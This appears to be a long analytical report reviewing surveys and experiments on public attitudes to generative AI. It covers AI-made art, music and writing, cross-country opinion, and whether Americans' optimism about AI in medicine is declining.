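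Interest in art made with AI appears to be falling. Luminate's *Consumer Survey Finds Increasing Discomfort With Generative AI in Music* (2026) reports that 44% of American consumers were less interested in music if AI had helped create it, while 24% were more interested. For film and television, the figures were 43% and 24%. Luminate, which sells data to the entertainment industry, found more interest in May 2025 than in September. WRVO's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026) adds that the decline through November was especially sharp among young people. But in Luminate's *How U.S. Audiences Feel About Gen AI in Entertainment Content*, people aged 13 to 17 were positive on balance about every medium, while those aged 18 to 24 were far more negative. Teenagers and young adults differ in much the same way about AI in schools.

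### Film

YouGov's *AI and Filmmaking* (2025) asked 1,106 adult American citizens from an opt-in panel which of 15 uses of AI in filmmaking were acceptable. The table gives 11 of those uses.

| Use of AI | Acceptable | Unacceptable | Acceptable, aged 18–29 | Acceptable, aged 65+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translating subtitles | 64% | 17% | 58% | 68% |
| Generating visual effects | 61% | 21% | 49% | 74% |
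| Editing footage | 45% | 34% | 41% | 43% |
| Making an actor look younger | 38% | 40% | 46% | 31% |
| Composing the score | 37% | 44% | 23% | 44% |
| Generating all visuals and sound from a human script | 33% | 42% | 23% | 45% |
| Writing the script | 25% | 57% | 19% | 25% |
| Re-creating dead actors | 18% | 59% | 23% | 13% |
| Making a film with no human actors or writers | 18% | 63% | 13% | 15% |
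| Playing a role a human would normally play | 18% | 65% | 11% | 17% |
| Replacing all the actors | 11% | 75% | 7% | 8% |

Translation was the most accepted use of AI, as it was in health care, and it ranked near the top in news. The task explanation fits visual effects less well, because designing a monster or a burning city is creative work. Audiences may accept AI in effects because they already think of them as something computers do. People most strongly opposed using AI to replace writers and performers, whom they can name and follow from film to film.

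Older people were much more accepting of AI effects and music than younger people, but less accepting of using AI to make an actor look younger. The age groups are small, so their figures could be off by seven percentage points or more. Among all respondents, 53% said an AI-generated character would make them less keen to see a live-action film, and 6% said it would make them keener.

### The same work under two labels

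Experiments can measure people's reactions, which surveys only ask them to predict, by showing everyone the same work and changing only what they believe about its maker. In *Bias against AI art can enhance perceptions of human creativity*, 119 people rated 28 images, randomly labelled so that half appeared to be AI-made and half human-made. The AI label lowered ratings by 0.18 points on average, a standardised effect of 0.51. The standardised effect compares the average drop with how much the drop varied from person to person, so a small drop can produce a large effect if most people share it.

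The label had its largest effect on how expensive an image seemed (0.45 points), followed by how skilful it seemed (0.30). Prejudice doesn't explain all of this, because a picture painted in an afternoon probably did require more skill than one generated from a typed sentence, even if the two look identical.

Readers also rate creative writing lower when they are told that AI was involved. For *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, Manav Raj, Justin Berg and Rob Seamans ran 16 experiments in which 27,491 people read creative writing by ChatGPT. Michigan Ross' *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds* reports an average drop of 6.2%. The researchers tried presenting the AI as more human and the story as a collaboration, but nothing reliably reduced the penalty. Readers found the writing less authentic when they believed AI was involved, which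 seemed to explain their lower ratings.

Both people and AI models judge writing more favourably when it is labelled as human-written. *The human-authorship halo* (2025) used versions of Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a 1947 book that retells one trivial incident in many styles. The human label raised favourable judgements by 13.7 percentage points among people and by 34.3 points among AI models.

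*Bias Against Artificial Intelligence in Visual Art* (Alwin de Rooij, 2025) combined the results of many experiments. Knowing that AI was involved had a moderate negative effect on how people judged a work's meaning, creativity and skill. It had small negative effects on liking, emotion and how people saw features such as colour. The size of the effects varied a great deal between studies. In *Bias against AI art is so deep it changes how viewers perceive* (2026), Dolan quotes De Rooij's caveat that many experiments presented AI as an independent artist, although artists mostly use it as a tool. That framing may have provoked stronger reactions than real exhibitions would.

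De Rooij found a weaker bias among younger people, whereas in Pew's survey younger people were the most negative. This may be because his studies date from 2017 to September 2024, and concern about AI among adults under 30 has risen sharply since 2024. It's also possible that young people object more in principle than when they are looking at a picture.

Results for music are the least consistent. *Human–AI emotional resonance in generative music* (He and Sun, 2026) reviewed 18 studies. In one, 120 people gave a piano recording lower ratings when they believed an AI had performed it. In another, 64 people heard AI-generated pop songs with random labels, and the AI label did not generally lower ratings and raised those for positive emotion. A third set of experiments found a clearer bias against AI in classical music than in electronic music, where listeners may expect a machine.

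Labelling music as AI-made can also change how people respond to it. *Is there a "mind" behind the music?* found that listeners imagined fewer and less engaging stories when they thought AI had composed a piece, regardless of who had composed it. University of Dayton's *Listeners say they hate AI music — until they press play* (2026) reports three studies in which 88% of consumers preferred human-made music in the abstract. After listening to a song for up to a minute, they rated it equally highly whether it was labelled as human-made or AI-made, but they were still 15% to 25% less willing to endorse it when it was labelled as AI-made. Some of the hostility to AI music may therefore reflect what people want to be seen enjoying.

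### What blind ratings add

People who rate a poem lower when it is labelled as AI-made may still be objecting to its quality, because those who are unsure whether it is good may treat the label as a hint. Blind ratings show what people think of the work without that hint.

In *Beauty Is Human*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) reanalysed an experiment with ten poems, five by poets such as Shakespeare and Dickinson and five by ChatGPT. The 230 people who had no information about who wrote the poems rated the AI ones higher, at 5.30 against 4.18 on a seven-point scale. Other participants read all ten with a label, and those who believed named poets had written them gave ratings 0.81 points higher than those who believed an AI had. Some of that gap may reflect the poets' reputations. But readers' objections to AI poems can't be only about quality, since readers preferred the AI poems when they didn't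 know who wrote them.

The same paper analyses a test on the blog Astral Codex Ten, in which 11,123 people guessed whether each of 50 pictures was by a human or an AI. They got about 61% right. Among those with the lowest opinion of AI art, 47% chose an AI picture as their favourite, and 80% of that group thought a human had made it. This shows that someone can sincerely dislike AI art and still love a particular piece of it. The test doesn't show how people react to ordinary AI images, because the participants were volunteers from the blog's readers and the organiser had screened out AI pictures with obvious faults.

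Chen and colleagues also found that people were 22 points more likely to judge a picture human-made if it was their favourite, after accounting for differences between pictures and between people. The data can't show whether believing that a human made a picture leads people to enjoy it more, or enjoying it leads them to believe that a human made it.

### Whether medicine is different

Evidence is mixed on whether people welcome AI more in medicine than in the arts. They would have a good reason to, since a correct diagnosis helps the patient whoever makes it, while many people value a painting partly because of who painted it.

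Across the seven situations Pew asked about, more people would feel worse about an AI-recommended treatment (45%) than about an AI song (38%). But the treatment also had the largest share of people who would feel better, so the net reactions to the two were about equal. The net reaction to the painting was more negative than either. The treatment and song questions aren't quite parallel, because the listener has already enjoyed the song, while the "promising" treatment hasn't worked yet. Learning that AI chose the treatment may give the patient a new reason to doubt that it will work. A question about a treatment that had already cured the respondent would be a closer match.

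Labels do harm in medicine too, as Reis and his colleagues found when they varied only the supposed source of medical advice.

Medicine and the arts seem to differ more in what would overcome people's objections to AI. When Quinnipiac asked people to suppose that AI had proved more accurate than a human at reading scans, only 14% wanted a human alone to read theirs. Pew's question similarly assumed that people already liked a painting, yet 49% said they would think less of it if they learned AI had made it. The comparison is unfair to the arts because Quinnipiac let people keep a human involved. But in the experiments by Raj and his colleagues, readers also gave lower ratings to writing that a human had produced with AI's help.

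No study cited here gave the same people equal proof of quality in both fields, so the contrast is plausible but not established. It may also depend more on the kind of work than on the sector. Few filmgoers mind who translated the subtitles, for example, but more than half of the people in Verasight's poll said that, as patients, they would trust only a human for emotional support.

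## Whether other countries show the same pattern

Most of the evidence that people rate AI more highly in medicine than in other fields comes from the United States, whose people are among the most worried about AI in the world. Other countries may differ both in their overall opinion of AI and in whether they rate it more highly in medicine. A difference in overall opinion doesn't imply a difference in this pattern, because people who dislike AI in nearly every other field could still accept it in hospitals.

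### Overall opinion of AI

Ipsos questioned 23,216 adults in 30 countries in spring 2025 for its yearly AI Monitor survey. Stanford HAI reports that 59% agreed that products and services using AI have more benefits than drawbacks, up from 55% a year earlier, while 52% agreed such products make them nervous. South-East Asia was among the most optimistic regions. More people were excited than nervous in Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Singapore, and over 80% expected AI to change their lives profoundly within three to five years. North Americans and Europeans were generally less excited and more nervous.

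*How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports gloomier views from a Pew survey of 25 countries, which asked Pew's usual question about concern and excitement. Across those countries, the median share was 34% for people more concerned than excited, 42% for those equally both and 16% for those more excited. No more than 30% were mainly excited in any country. Concern was highest in the United States and Italy, at 50%, and lowest in South Korea, at 16%.

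*Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025), the largest of the three studies, covered 48,340 people in 47 countries. Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues carried it out for the University of Melbourne and the accounting and consulting firm KPMG. Over 80% of employees in India, China, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates said they used AI at work at least semi-regularly, and trust in AI at work was similarly high. In most North American and European countries, about half of employees used it and between 40% and 48% trusted it.

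AI also worries many people outside the West. Zhang and Johnson, in *AI becomes a top global concern*, describe a poll by the British research firm Public First of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, including Japan and Singapore. Just over a third ranked AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, putting it ahead of immigration and energy security.

### Why online surveys find more enthusiasm

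Part of the contrast between regions comes from how pollsters find people. Online panels can resemble the population fairly well in rich countries, where nearly everyone is online, but in poorer countries their members tend to be younger, more urban and better educated than the population as a whole. Pew instead interviewed people face to face in ten countries, including India, Indonesia, Kenya and Nigeria, and by telephone in most of the others.

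The table compares Pew's results with those of the online survey of about 21,000 adults that Ipsos ran for Google in autumn 2025. Ipsos did not offer an "equally both" answer, so the last column leaves out everyone who gave Pew that answer or no answer.

| Country | Ipsos: more excited | Pew: more excited | Pew: equally both | Pew: more concerned | Pew: excited, among those who took a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
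| Nigeria | 80% | 20% | 36% | 24% | 45% |
| India | 69% | 16% | 39% | 19% | 46% |
| South Africa | 65% | 18% | 42% | 30% | 38% |
| Japan | 44% | 16% | 55% | 28% | 36% |
| France | 43% | 15% | 49% | 35% | 30% |
| United States | 33% | 10% | 38% | 50% | 17% |

In the United States, the first and last columns differ by 16 points. Both pollsters used random samples there, so an unrepresentative panel can't explain the gap. Most of it probably comes from the wording. The gaps are smaller in Japan (8 points) and France (13 points), but between 23 and 35 points in India, South Africa and Nigeria. The most likely reason for the larger gaps is that Ipsos interviewed people online in those three countries.

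The order of the countries is nearly the same in both columns, so Nigerians and Indians seem to be more favourable to AI than Americans. But the difference is much smaller than online surveys suggest. Nigeria leads the United States by 47 points in the Ipsos survey and by fewer than 30 in Pew's.

Many people in poorer countries also have no opinion. In India, 26% of the people Pew interviewed chose none of the three answers. Fewer than half of adults in India and Kenya had heard even a little about AI. An online panel will include few of these people and too many who are online almost constantly, a group that Poushter and colleagues found was more likely than others to be mainly excited. Age adds to the distortion. In Israel, 46% of adults under 35 were mainly excited, compared with 15% of those aged 50 and over.

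The figures on AI at work are the hardest to take at face value. The finding that more than four in five Indian employees use AI regularly is hard to reconcile with the finding that most Indian adults had heard nothing about it or couldn't say. Stanford HAI warns that the Nigerian respondents in the Melbourne study were disproportionately urban and highly educated, and points out that in data on whole populations, AI use rises with a country's income. Gillespie and colleagues found that the differences between countries remained after they adjusted for age and education. That helps, but a graduate who joins a survey panel may still use AI far more than a graduate of the same age who doesn't.

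### Agreeing with statements

The AI Monitor also asks people whether they agree with a series of statements. Some people tend to agree with any statement in a poll, and this tendency is more common in some countries than in others. People can also agree with two opposite statements. According to Ipsos' *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands*, 52% said that products using AI made them excited and 53% said nervous, so at least 5% said both. In India, the share who were nervous rose by 14 points in a year, while the share who were excited rose by two.

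Indonesians' answers vary greatly with the format of the question. Indonesia and China had the most excited respondents in the AI Monitor, but in Pew's survey only 14% of Indonesians were more excited than concerned, slightly below the median. YouGov's *AI's rise sparks more caution than optimism across 17 markets* reports a survey that used a third format, in which people described their feelings about AI's growing role in everyday life. Indonesians were the most likely to describe themselves as cautious, at 34%. YouGov uses online panels, as the AI Monitor does, so an unusually urban and educated sample can't be the only reason Indonesians seem so excited in the AI Monitor.

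A habit of agreeing isn't the only reason either, because someone who agrees with everything would also agree that AI makes them nervous, and fewer than half of Indonesians did. It is plausible that many Indonesians like AI products, which the AI Monitor's statements are about, but are wary of what AI will do to daily life.

### Why some countries are more hopeful

Expectations about jobs are one likely reason for the real differences that remain. Ipsos says excitement about AI "seems tied to economic outlooks". People in China, Indonesia, Thailand and Singapore were more positive than North Americans and Europeans about AI's effect on the job market and their own work. In the Google survey, more than 60% of people in Nigeria, Japan, Mexico, South Korea, India and the United Arab Emirates expected AI to create more jobs than it eliminated, whereas 68% of Canadians expected it to eliminate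 jobs. Japan and South Korea are rich, so this optimism isn't limited to countries with low and rising incomes.

Trust in government differs even more. In the AI Monitor, 81% of Singaporeans and 76% of Indonesians trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, compared with 31% of Americans and an average of 54% across countries. Pew asked a similar question about effective regulation and found trust at 89% in India, 74% in Indonesia, 44% in the United States and 22% in Greece. The two Indonesian results are close even though Pew interviewed people face to face and the AI Monitor used an online panel, so online sampling probably didn't create the high trust there.

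Poushter and colleagues found that people who are more enthusiastic about AI are generally more likely to trust their own country to regulate it. Trust may make people less worried about AI, or people who like AI may think there is less for a regulator to get wrong. The survey can't show which explanation is right because it asked each person only once. South Korea, the least concerned country, and Greece, one of the most concerned, would be good places to study this further.

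Rich countries also differ from one another. YouGov's *English-speaking Western countries more negative about AI than Western Europeans* reports an August 2025 survey of nine countries. Between 25% and 28% of Americans, Australians, Britons and Canadians thought AI's benefits would outweigh its drawbacks, compared with 49% of Spaniards and 42% of Danes. YouGov used the same method in countries with similar levels of internet access, so sampling is less likely to explain this gap.

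Pew's results mostly agree, with Italy the one large exception. About half of Americans and Australians were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 29% of Germans and 35% of the French. Italians were as concerned as Americans in Pew's survey, but they lean positive in YouGov's data. *Public adoption, sentiment, feelings and regulatory demands on AI, Big Tech* (English, Posthofen and colleagues, 2026) reports that 36% of Italians said AI's benefits outweighed its risks, while 22% said the reverse. Pew surveyed Italians by telephone and asked about AI in daily life, and either difference could have affected the results. Whether a country is English-speaking is therefore at best a rough guide to its opinion of AI.

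In every country that English and colleagues studied, including countries favourable to AI such as Spain, a majority preferred effective regulation to free development, even if regulation slowed AI down.

### Medicine's place in nine Western countries

YouGov's nine-country survey is also the best source on whether medicine leads outside the United States. YouGov asked whether AI's impact so far had been positive or negative in 17 areas of life. Medicine's net score (positive minus negative) was between +21 and +50 in every country. The table shows the lowest and highest national scores for seven of the areas.

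| Area | Lowest net score | Highest net score | Distance between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthcare and medicine | +21 | +50 | 29 |
| Convenience of daily life | +17 | +52 | 35 |
| Convenience of everyday work | +15 | +50 | 35 |
| Transportation | +8 | +43 | 35 |
| Fighting crime | +2 | +39 | 37 |
| Creative culture | −25 | +30 | 55 |
| Job security | −56 | +10 | 66 |

News, national democracy, dating, international security and the effect on the oldest generations had negative scores in all nine countries. Medicine therefore scored more than 20 net points above news and democracy in every country. This is strong evidence that the contrast between medicine and politics isn't unique to the United States.

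Medicine did not come first in all nine countries, however. In one, daily convenience scored +52, higher than medicine scored anywhere. In the United States, medicine scored highest of the 17 areas, but only narrowly. YouGov found 43% positive and 23% negative about medicine, compared with 41% and 24% about the convenience of daily life. Pew's ten sectors didn't include convenience, and this omission made medicine look more exceptional than it was.

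The size of medicine's lead varies a great deal between countries. Britons gave creative culture a net score of −25, so medicine led it by at least 46 points in Britain. Spaniards gave creative culture +30, so medicine led it by at most 20 points there. Medicine's lead over jobs was at least 77 net points in Britain and at most 40 in Spain. English and colleagues report that 61% of Germans thought AI had been good for healthcare and 55% thought it had been good for fighting crime, a difference of six points. The difference was 17 points in the United States, although a much smaller share of Americans thought AI had been good for healthcare.

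In these countries, the less people like AI overall, the more medicine stands out as an exception. Medicine is not an exception in Spain, where people are fairly content with AI in the arts and at work too.

If the type of task explains medicine's lead, sectors should rank much the same in every country, and YouGov found that they do at the top and bottom of the list. But painting and songwriting are the same kind of work in Spain as in Britain, so the task can't explain why one country welcomes AI in the arts and the other doesn't. Spaniards and Britons may have had different uses of AI in mind, or their general attitude to AI may affect their view of its use in the arts more than in medicine.

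The spillover explanation fits less well. If distrust of AI spread evenly to every sector, medicine's score would vary between countries as much as the score for the arts, but it varied about half as much, and less than any other score in the table. Distrust does affect medicine, whose score in the United States was at or near the bottom of the nine. Comparing countries in a single month can't show what happens within one country as distrust grows.

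### When the question is about one's own experience

In its 2025 survey, the Reuters Institute asked people in six countries how much better or worse the use of generative AI by twelve kinds of organisation and people would make "your experience of interacting with each". Averaged across the countries, 29% expected a better experience and 22% a worse one.

Healthcare professionals came third, with a net score of +18, behind search engine companies (+26) and scientists (+22). Retailers (+15), social media companies (+9), banks (+6), the military (+5) and law enforcement (+3) followed. Only the news media (−3), national governments (−6) and politicians (−13) had negative scores.

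Medicine still led news by 21 net points and politics by 31 when people were asked a personal question. This counts against the version of the wording explanation in which people are hopeful about medicine only when they think of the whole country over 20 years. But healthcare was only three points ahead of shops. Few people expect a retailer's AI to save lives, so they seem to treat medicine as one service among several when they judge it by what it is like to deal with.

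Simon and colleagues caution that most people know little about how institutions use generative AI, and suggest that their answers partly reflect cues from popular culture, the news and prominent people, which are more positive about science than about politics. People didn't think generative AI was especially common in healthcare or science, but they still expected to benefit from its use there. They thought it was common in the news media and expected little good from it. Opinions of AI in medicine abroad therefore seem to rest largely on what people expect from it, as they do in the United States.

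The survey also shows the difference between overall mood and ranking. In Britain, 20% of people thought generative AI would make society as a whole better, while 49% thought it would make society worse. More people expected improvement than harm in Argentina (46% to 25%) and Japan (42% to 13%). Argentina is another country where the survey method matters, since 39% of Argentines in Pew's face-to-face survey were mainly concerned about AI and only 13% were mainly excited.

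### Trust in Britain

British polls come closest to testing whether medicine keeps its lead when people are asked about trust instead of impact. The UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS, 2025) asked adults in Great Britain which public services, if any, they would trust to use AI for some of their tasks.

Transport came first, at 35%, followed by healthcare at 32% and education at 31%. Healthcare led education by one point, compared with medicine's 20-point lead in Pew's American survey. Social care and defence came last, at 19% each. The 13-point gap between healthcare and social care fits the task explanation, because social care largely involves looking after people in person. The near tie between healthcare and education fits only if Britons were thinking of administrative tasks, such as timetables and paperwork, in both.

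In December 2025, YouGov found that no business sector in the United Kingdom had more people trusting its use of AI than distrusting it. Scepticism was particularly high about finance, healthcare and travel. Yet a few months earlier, Britons had been clearly positive about AI's impact on healthcare and medicine.

These results support the wording explanation better than any American evidence does, because that explanation predicts a large lead on questions about AI's impact and little or none on questions about how far people would rely on AI themselves. But the results have other possible explanations. Trust in a public service depends on what people think of the service as well as of AI, and a question about businesses may have made Britons think of private clinics and health apps. In the same YouGov survey, 72% wouldn't trust AI to act on their behalf without approval, so some people may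 have been picturing AI that acts alone. Mistakes in healthcare, finance and travel can also be expensive or dangerous, and high stakes seem to lower support for AI in the United States as well.

### Medicine's rank and lead, country by country

The next table lists the surveys in which the same people, or random halves of one sample, answered questions about AI in medicine and in other sectors. Leads are percentage-point differences in the share of favourable answers unless the table gives them as net points.

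| Place and survey | What people judged | Medicine's rank | Medicine's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, Pew, 2024 | Impact over 20 years | 1st of 10 | 20 over schools, 34 over news |
| United States, YouGov, 2025 | Impact so far | 1st of 17 | 14 over schools, 26 over news |
| Germany, YouGov, 2025 | Impact so far | Not published | 6 over fighting crime |
| Britain, YouGov, 2025 | Impact so far | Not published | At least 46 net points over the arts |
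| Spain, YouGov, 2025 | Impact so far | Not published | At most 20 net points over the arts |
| Great Britain, ONS, 2025 | Trust to use AI for some tasks | 2nd | 1 over education, 13 over social care |
| Average of six countries, Reuters Institute, 2025 | Own experience | 3rd of 12 | 21 net points over news, 3 over retailers |

This evidence is weakest for the countries most enthusiastic about AI. YouGov's comparison covers only Western countries. The Reuters Institute's survey included Argentina and Japan but didn't ask about schools. It also published its sector scores as averages across countries, so a high rank for medicine in one country could hide a low rank in another. Neither survey covered India, Africa or South-East Asia. If those places resemble Spain, medicine's lead there will be small. This would be hard to check with online panels, which would miss many of the people with the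 least access to doctors.

### What academic studies agree on

Academic studies also tend to cover the same countries. Of the 251 studies that Biały and colleagues reviewed, 28.3% covered the United States, followed by Germany (9.6%), the United Kingdom (9.2%) and China (8.4%). India accounted for 5.6%. Only about one study in ten compared several countries. The researchers used English search phrases such as "public attitudes", so they probably missed work in other languages.

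Within those limits, the studies all find that people's attitudes depend heavily on where AI is used. The review contrasts settings that people associate with care and fairness, such as healthcare and education, with settings they associate with control and surveillance, such as policing and defence. That grouping fits the British trust figures, in which healthcare and education nearly tied and defence came last. It fits the German results poorly, because fighting crime was almost as popular a use of AI there as healthcare. It also doesn't explain why Americans rate AI in medicine so far above AI in schools.

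Biały and colleagues also complain that researchers treat "attitude", "acceptance" and "trust" as the same thing. In healthcare, Britons view AI's impact favourably but are sceptical about trusting it, so a study's conclusion about them would depend on which it measured.

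## Whether optimism about medicine is declining

The spillover explanation implies that Americans should be losing hope in medical AI as distrust of AI grows. Only a few pollsters have repeated a question about medical AI in the same words, and their results conflict. Pew found almost no change between 2022 and 2026, while a poll for Ohio State University's medical centre found a ten-point fall in about two years.

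### Two polls that disagree

Pew asked whether using AI for things like diagnosis and treatment would lead to better or worse health for patients. Pew Research Center's *60% of Americans Would Be Uncomfortable With Provider Relying on AI* (2023) reports the answers of 11,004 adults surveyed in December 2022, and Yam and colleagues report those of 3,488 adults surveyed in June 2026. Ohio State University Wexner Medical Center instead asked about people's own care and efficiency.

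| Answer | Earlier poll | Latest poll |
|---|---|---|
| Pew: patients' health will be better | 38% (December 2022) | 37% (June 2026) |
| Pew: patients' health will be worse | 33% | 36% |
| Pew: not much difference | 27% | 26% |
| Ohio State: open to AI as part of their care | 52% (2024) | 42% (January 2026) |
| Ohio State: AI can make some health processes more efficient | 64% | 55% |

Chance can't explain Ohio State's result. The 2026 poll of 1,007 adults had a margin of error of 3.5 points. If the 2024 poll was about the same size, the margin for the difference between them is √(3.5² + 3.5²), or about five points, and both falls are well above that. In Pew's larger surveys, the one-point drop in hope could easily be due to chance, and the three-point rise in pessimism is close to the most that chance would normally produce.

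The samples are also too alike to explain the disagreement. Both pollsters used probability samples, and the same research firm, SSRS, carried out both 2026 surveys, mostly online. Ohio State's survey was only in English (SSRS 2026), while Pew's was also available in Spanish (Pasquini 2026, *Methodology*). But Hispanic adults became more pessimistic in Pew's survey, so leaving out those who speak only Spanish would probably have reduced the fall in optimism that Ohio State found.

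The wording is a more likely cause. Pew asked about AI's impact on patients in general, while Ohio State's question is closer to a comfort question. Someone might still expect AI to help patients overall but have become less willing to have it used in their own care. Ohio State's release doesn't give the exact question or the answer options, and the centre describes the result in two ways. The release reports that 42% are "open" to AI in their care, while a video, Ohio State University Wexner Medical Center's *Public comfort with AI in health care falls, Ohio State survey finds* (2026), reports that 40% are "comfortable" with it. A change in the answer options after 2024 could explain part of the fall, as it may have in Pew's own comfort question, but nothing the centre has published suggests there was one.

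The two polls also started at different times, and this may matter most. Pew has no results on the outcomes question between 2022 and 2026, so it would have missed a rise in optimism followed by a fall. General opinion of AI improved and then worsened in this way in a yearly survey by Gallup and Bentley University. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that 40% of Americans thought AI did more harm than good in 2023, 31% in 2025 and 39% in 2026. A poll that began in 2025 would have shown a sharp turn against AI, even though opinion in 2026 was almost the same as in 2023.

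If opinion of medical AI also improved until about 2024 and then worsened, Pew and Ohio State could both be right. Americans would be less hopeful than they were two years ago and about as hopeful as they were a few weeks after ChatGPT's release. But Pew's yearly question on concern and excitement shows no such improvement around 2024, so the rise and fall may appear only on some questions.

Another series that began in 2024 also shows a fall. Angus Reid Forum USA's *Americans Skip the Bot Doc* (2026) reports a study of 1,043 people by two commercial research firms, in which trust in AI in health care fell from 52% to 44%. The study is weaker evidence than Ohio State's poll. Its headline is that adoption of AI for health has declined, but according to the television programme Good Morning America, KFF found that the share of Americans using AI at least monthly for health information and advice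 rose from 17% in 2024 to 29% in 2026. Only 14% of people in the commercial study used AI for such purposes at all, so its sample or question must have differed considerably from KFF's.

### Younger and older adults

Pew's overall figures have held steady, but younger and older adults have moved sharply in opposite directions. In 2022, adults under 30 were more hopeful than those aged 65 and over. Between 2022 and 2026, the share of adults under 30 who expect AI to make patients' health worse rose from 29% to 45%, and only 31% now expect AI to improve it. Among those aged 65 and over, the share expecting better health rose eight points to 42%, and 26% now expect worse.

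Adults under 30 are about a fifth of the adult population, so a 16-point rise among them adds about three points to the national figure for "worse". That accounts for the whole national rise, so pessimism among adults aged 30 and over must have stayed about the same on balance. Pessimism also rose by 11 points among Hispanic adults and 12 points among Black adults. Both groups are younger on average than the rest of the population, so some of this is probably the same shift among young adults.

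About three in ten of the under-30s in 2026 were still children when Pew first asked in 2022. These new adults can't account for the change by themselves, so many other young adults must have changed their minds. If everyone who was already an adult had kept the same opinion, about 84% of the new adults would have had to expect worse health to bring the group's figure up to 45%.

This age pattern fits Ravi Tripathi's hype-cycle forecast, which implies that the people who have tried AI for their health should be the ones turning against it. Younger adults use chatbots for health more than older people do, and they have turned against medical AI while the oldest have warmed to it.

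People who use AI for health don't seem disappointed, though. Nearly all of those in Pew's chatbot survey found the information at least somewhat helpful, and 88% of users in the Angus Reid study trusted AI in health care. These figures may miss disappointed users who have stopped using it. Still, if disappointment had lowered national opinion by ten points, it should also have slowed the growth in use, and KFF found that use grew by more than two-thirds. Young adults are probably pessimistic for some other reason.

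### Health records

Pew also asked in both 2022 and 2026 about some of AI's side effects on health care. These answers are harder to compare because many people in 2026 said they weren't sure, an answer that doesn't appear in the 2022 results. Counting only the people who expected a change for better or worse roughly corrects for this.

| Expected effect of AI on ... | Better / worse, 2022 | Better / worse, 2026 | "Worse" among those expecting a change |
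|---|---|---|---|
| Patients' health | 38% / 33% | 37% / 36% | 46%, then 49% |
| Relationships between patients and providers | 13% / 57% | 10% / 47% | 81%, then 82% |
| Security of patients' health information | 22% / 37% | 8% / 51% | 63%, then 86% |

Between 2022 and 2026, Pew found little change in how people expect AI to affect patients' health and their relationships with doctors, but people became much more worried about the security of their health records. The share expecting AI to make security worse rose by 14 points, even though people could now answer that they weren't sure. Pew asked about health records in 2022 and health information in 2026, but that difference is too small to explain the rise.

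Opinion of medical AI has worsened most on security, the part that depends least on medicine and most on how technology companies handle data. This is some of the best evidence for spillover, because people seem to apply their fears about data security in general to hospitals. Gottfried and colleagues found in February 2026 that 71% of Americans expected AI to make their personal information in general less secure, while 3% expected it to become more secure.

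People also have reasons to worry that come from medicine itself. In 2024 hackers broke into Change Healthcare, which processes insurance claims for much of American medicine, and took data on more than 100 million people. Someone notified of that attack might expect AI to make such problems worse without having any view of AI companies. And if general distrust of AI has affected people's views about medical records, it has not yet spread much further, since expectations about patients' health have stayed nearly level.

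### Trust in AI companies

The spillover argument assumes that distrust of AI and of the companies behind it is growing. Distrust is high. In September 2026, Quinnipiac University found that 74% of adults had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45% who had none. Only 3% had a lot of trust. But a single poll can't show whether distrust is growing.

According to trend tables from the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026), the share of respondents who thought that the people leading AI development did not represent their interests rose from 37% in April 2025 to 47% in March 2026. The share who thought they did stayed at 5%, and the share who didn't know enough to say fell from 54% to 46%, so most of the new distrust seems to come from people who previously had no opinion. Trust in the information that AI produces, however, barely changed over the same period.

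Americans trust companies to use AI responsibly slightly more than they did in 2023, but less than in 2025. Gallup found that 27% trusted businesses a lot or some on this in 2026, compared with 31% in 2025 and 21% in 2023, the first year of the Bentley-Gallup survey. Among adults under 30, trust fell from 30% to 20% between 2025 and 2026, and the share with no trust at all rose from 29% to 41%.

People can also distrust a company's motives without doubting that it will help medicine. CBS News (2026) asked 2,064 adults in May why AI companies encourage the use of AI. Large majorities thought the companies wanted power and to replace workers, but a smaller majority also thought they wanted scientific and medical advances. If distrust of companies spread easily to medicine, fewer people should have thought the companies wanted medical advances.

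### Does distrust spread from one sector to another?

The strongest evidence that concern about AI in general is not spreading to medicine comes from comparing two Pew questions. McClain and Park report that the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% to 52% between December 2022 and June 2026, a period that includes the largest jump in general concern Pew has recorded. Hopes for patients barely changed over the same period, with the share expecting AI to make patients' health worse rising by three points.

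Young adults, however, have become more negative about both AI in medicine and AI in general. Their pessimism about AI's effect on patients' health has risen by 16 points since 2022, and their general concern about AI rose by the same amount between 2024 and 2026. In Gallup's survey, the share of under-30s who think AI does more harm than good rose from 30% in 2023 to 47% in 2026.

Quinnipiac University's polls show something similar, allowing for a change in wording. Quinnipiac asked about "medical advances" in April 2025 and "health care" in March 2026, which should have lowered the answers of every generation by a similar amount. The table shows the share of each generation who expected more good than harm in each poll.

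| Generation | Daily life, 2025 and 2026 | Medicine, 2025 and 2026 | Extra fall for medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gen Z | 47%, 36% | 68%, 44% | 13 points |
| Millennials | 44%, 40% | 62%, 48% | 10 points |
| Gen X | 40%, 33% | 56%, 37% | 12 points |
| Baby boomers | 30%, 33% | 58%, 48% | 13 points |
| Silent Generation | 23%, 22% | 43%, 33% | 9 points |

In every generation, hope for medicine fell by 9 to 13 points more than hope for daily life. The change of term is the most obvious explanation for this nearly constant difference. If the new term lowered each generation's figure for medicine by about 11 points, Gen Z really became about 13 points less hopeful about medicine, while baby boomers hardly changed. Pew found a similar pattern by age with a question whose subject stayed the same. Each generation is a small group in a poll of this size, so it is partly luck that the difference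 is so consistent. The table also doesn't rule out that hope for medicine fell by an extra 11 points in every generation for some other reason.

Opinion fell on both subjects at once, but that doesn't prove distrust spread from one to the other. Young adults' fears about work could be lowering their opinion of AI in every area. Gallup found that the share of under-30s expecting AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 62% to 75% in a year. A loss of faith in institutions, including hospitals, would have the same effect. Some people may also have had a bad experience with AI in medicine and come to think worse of AI in general.

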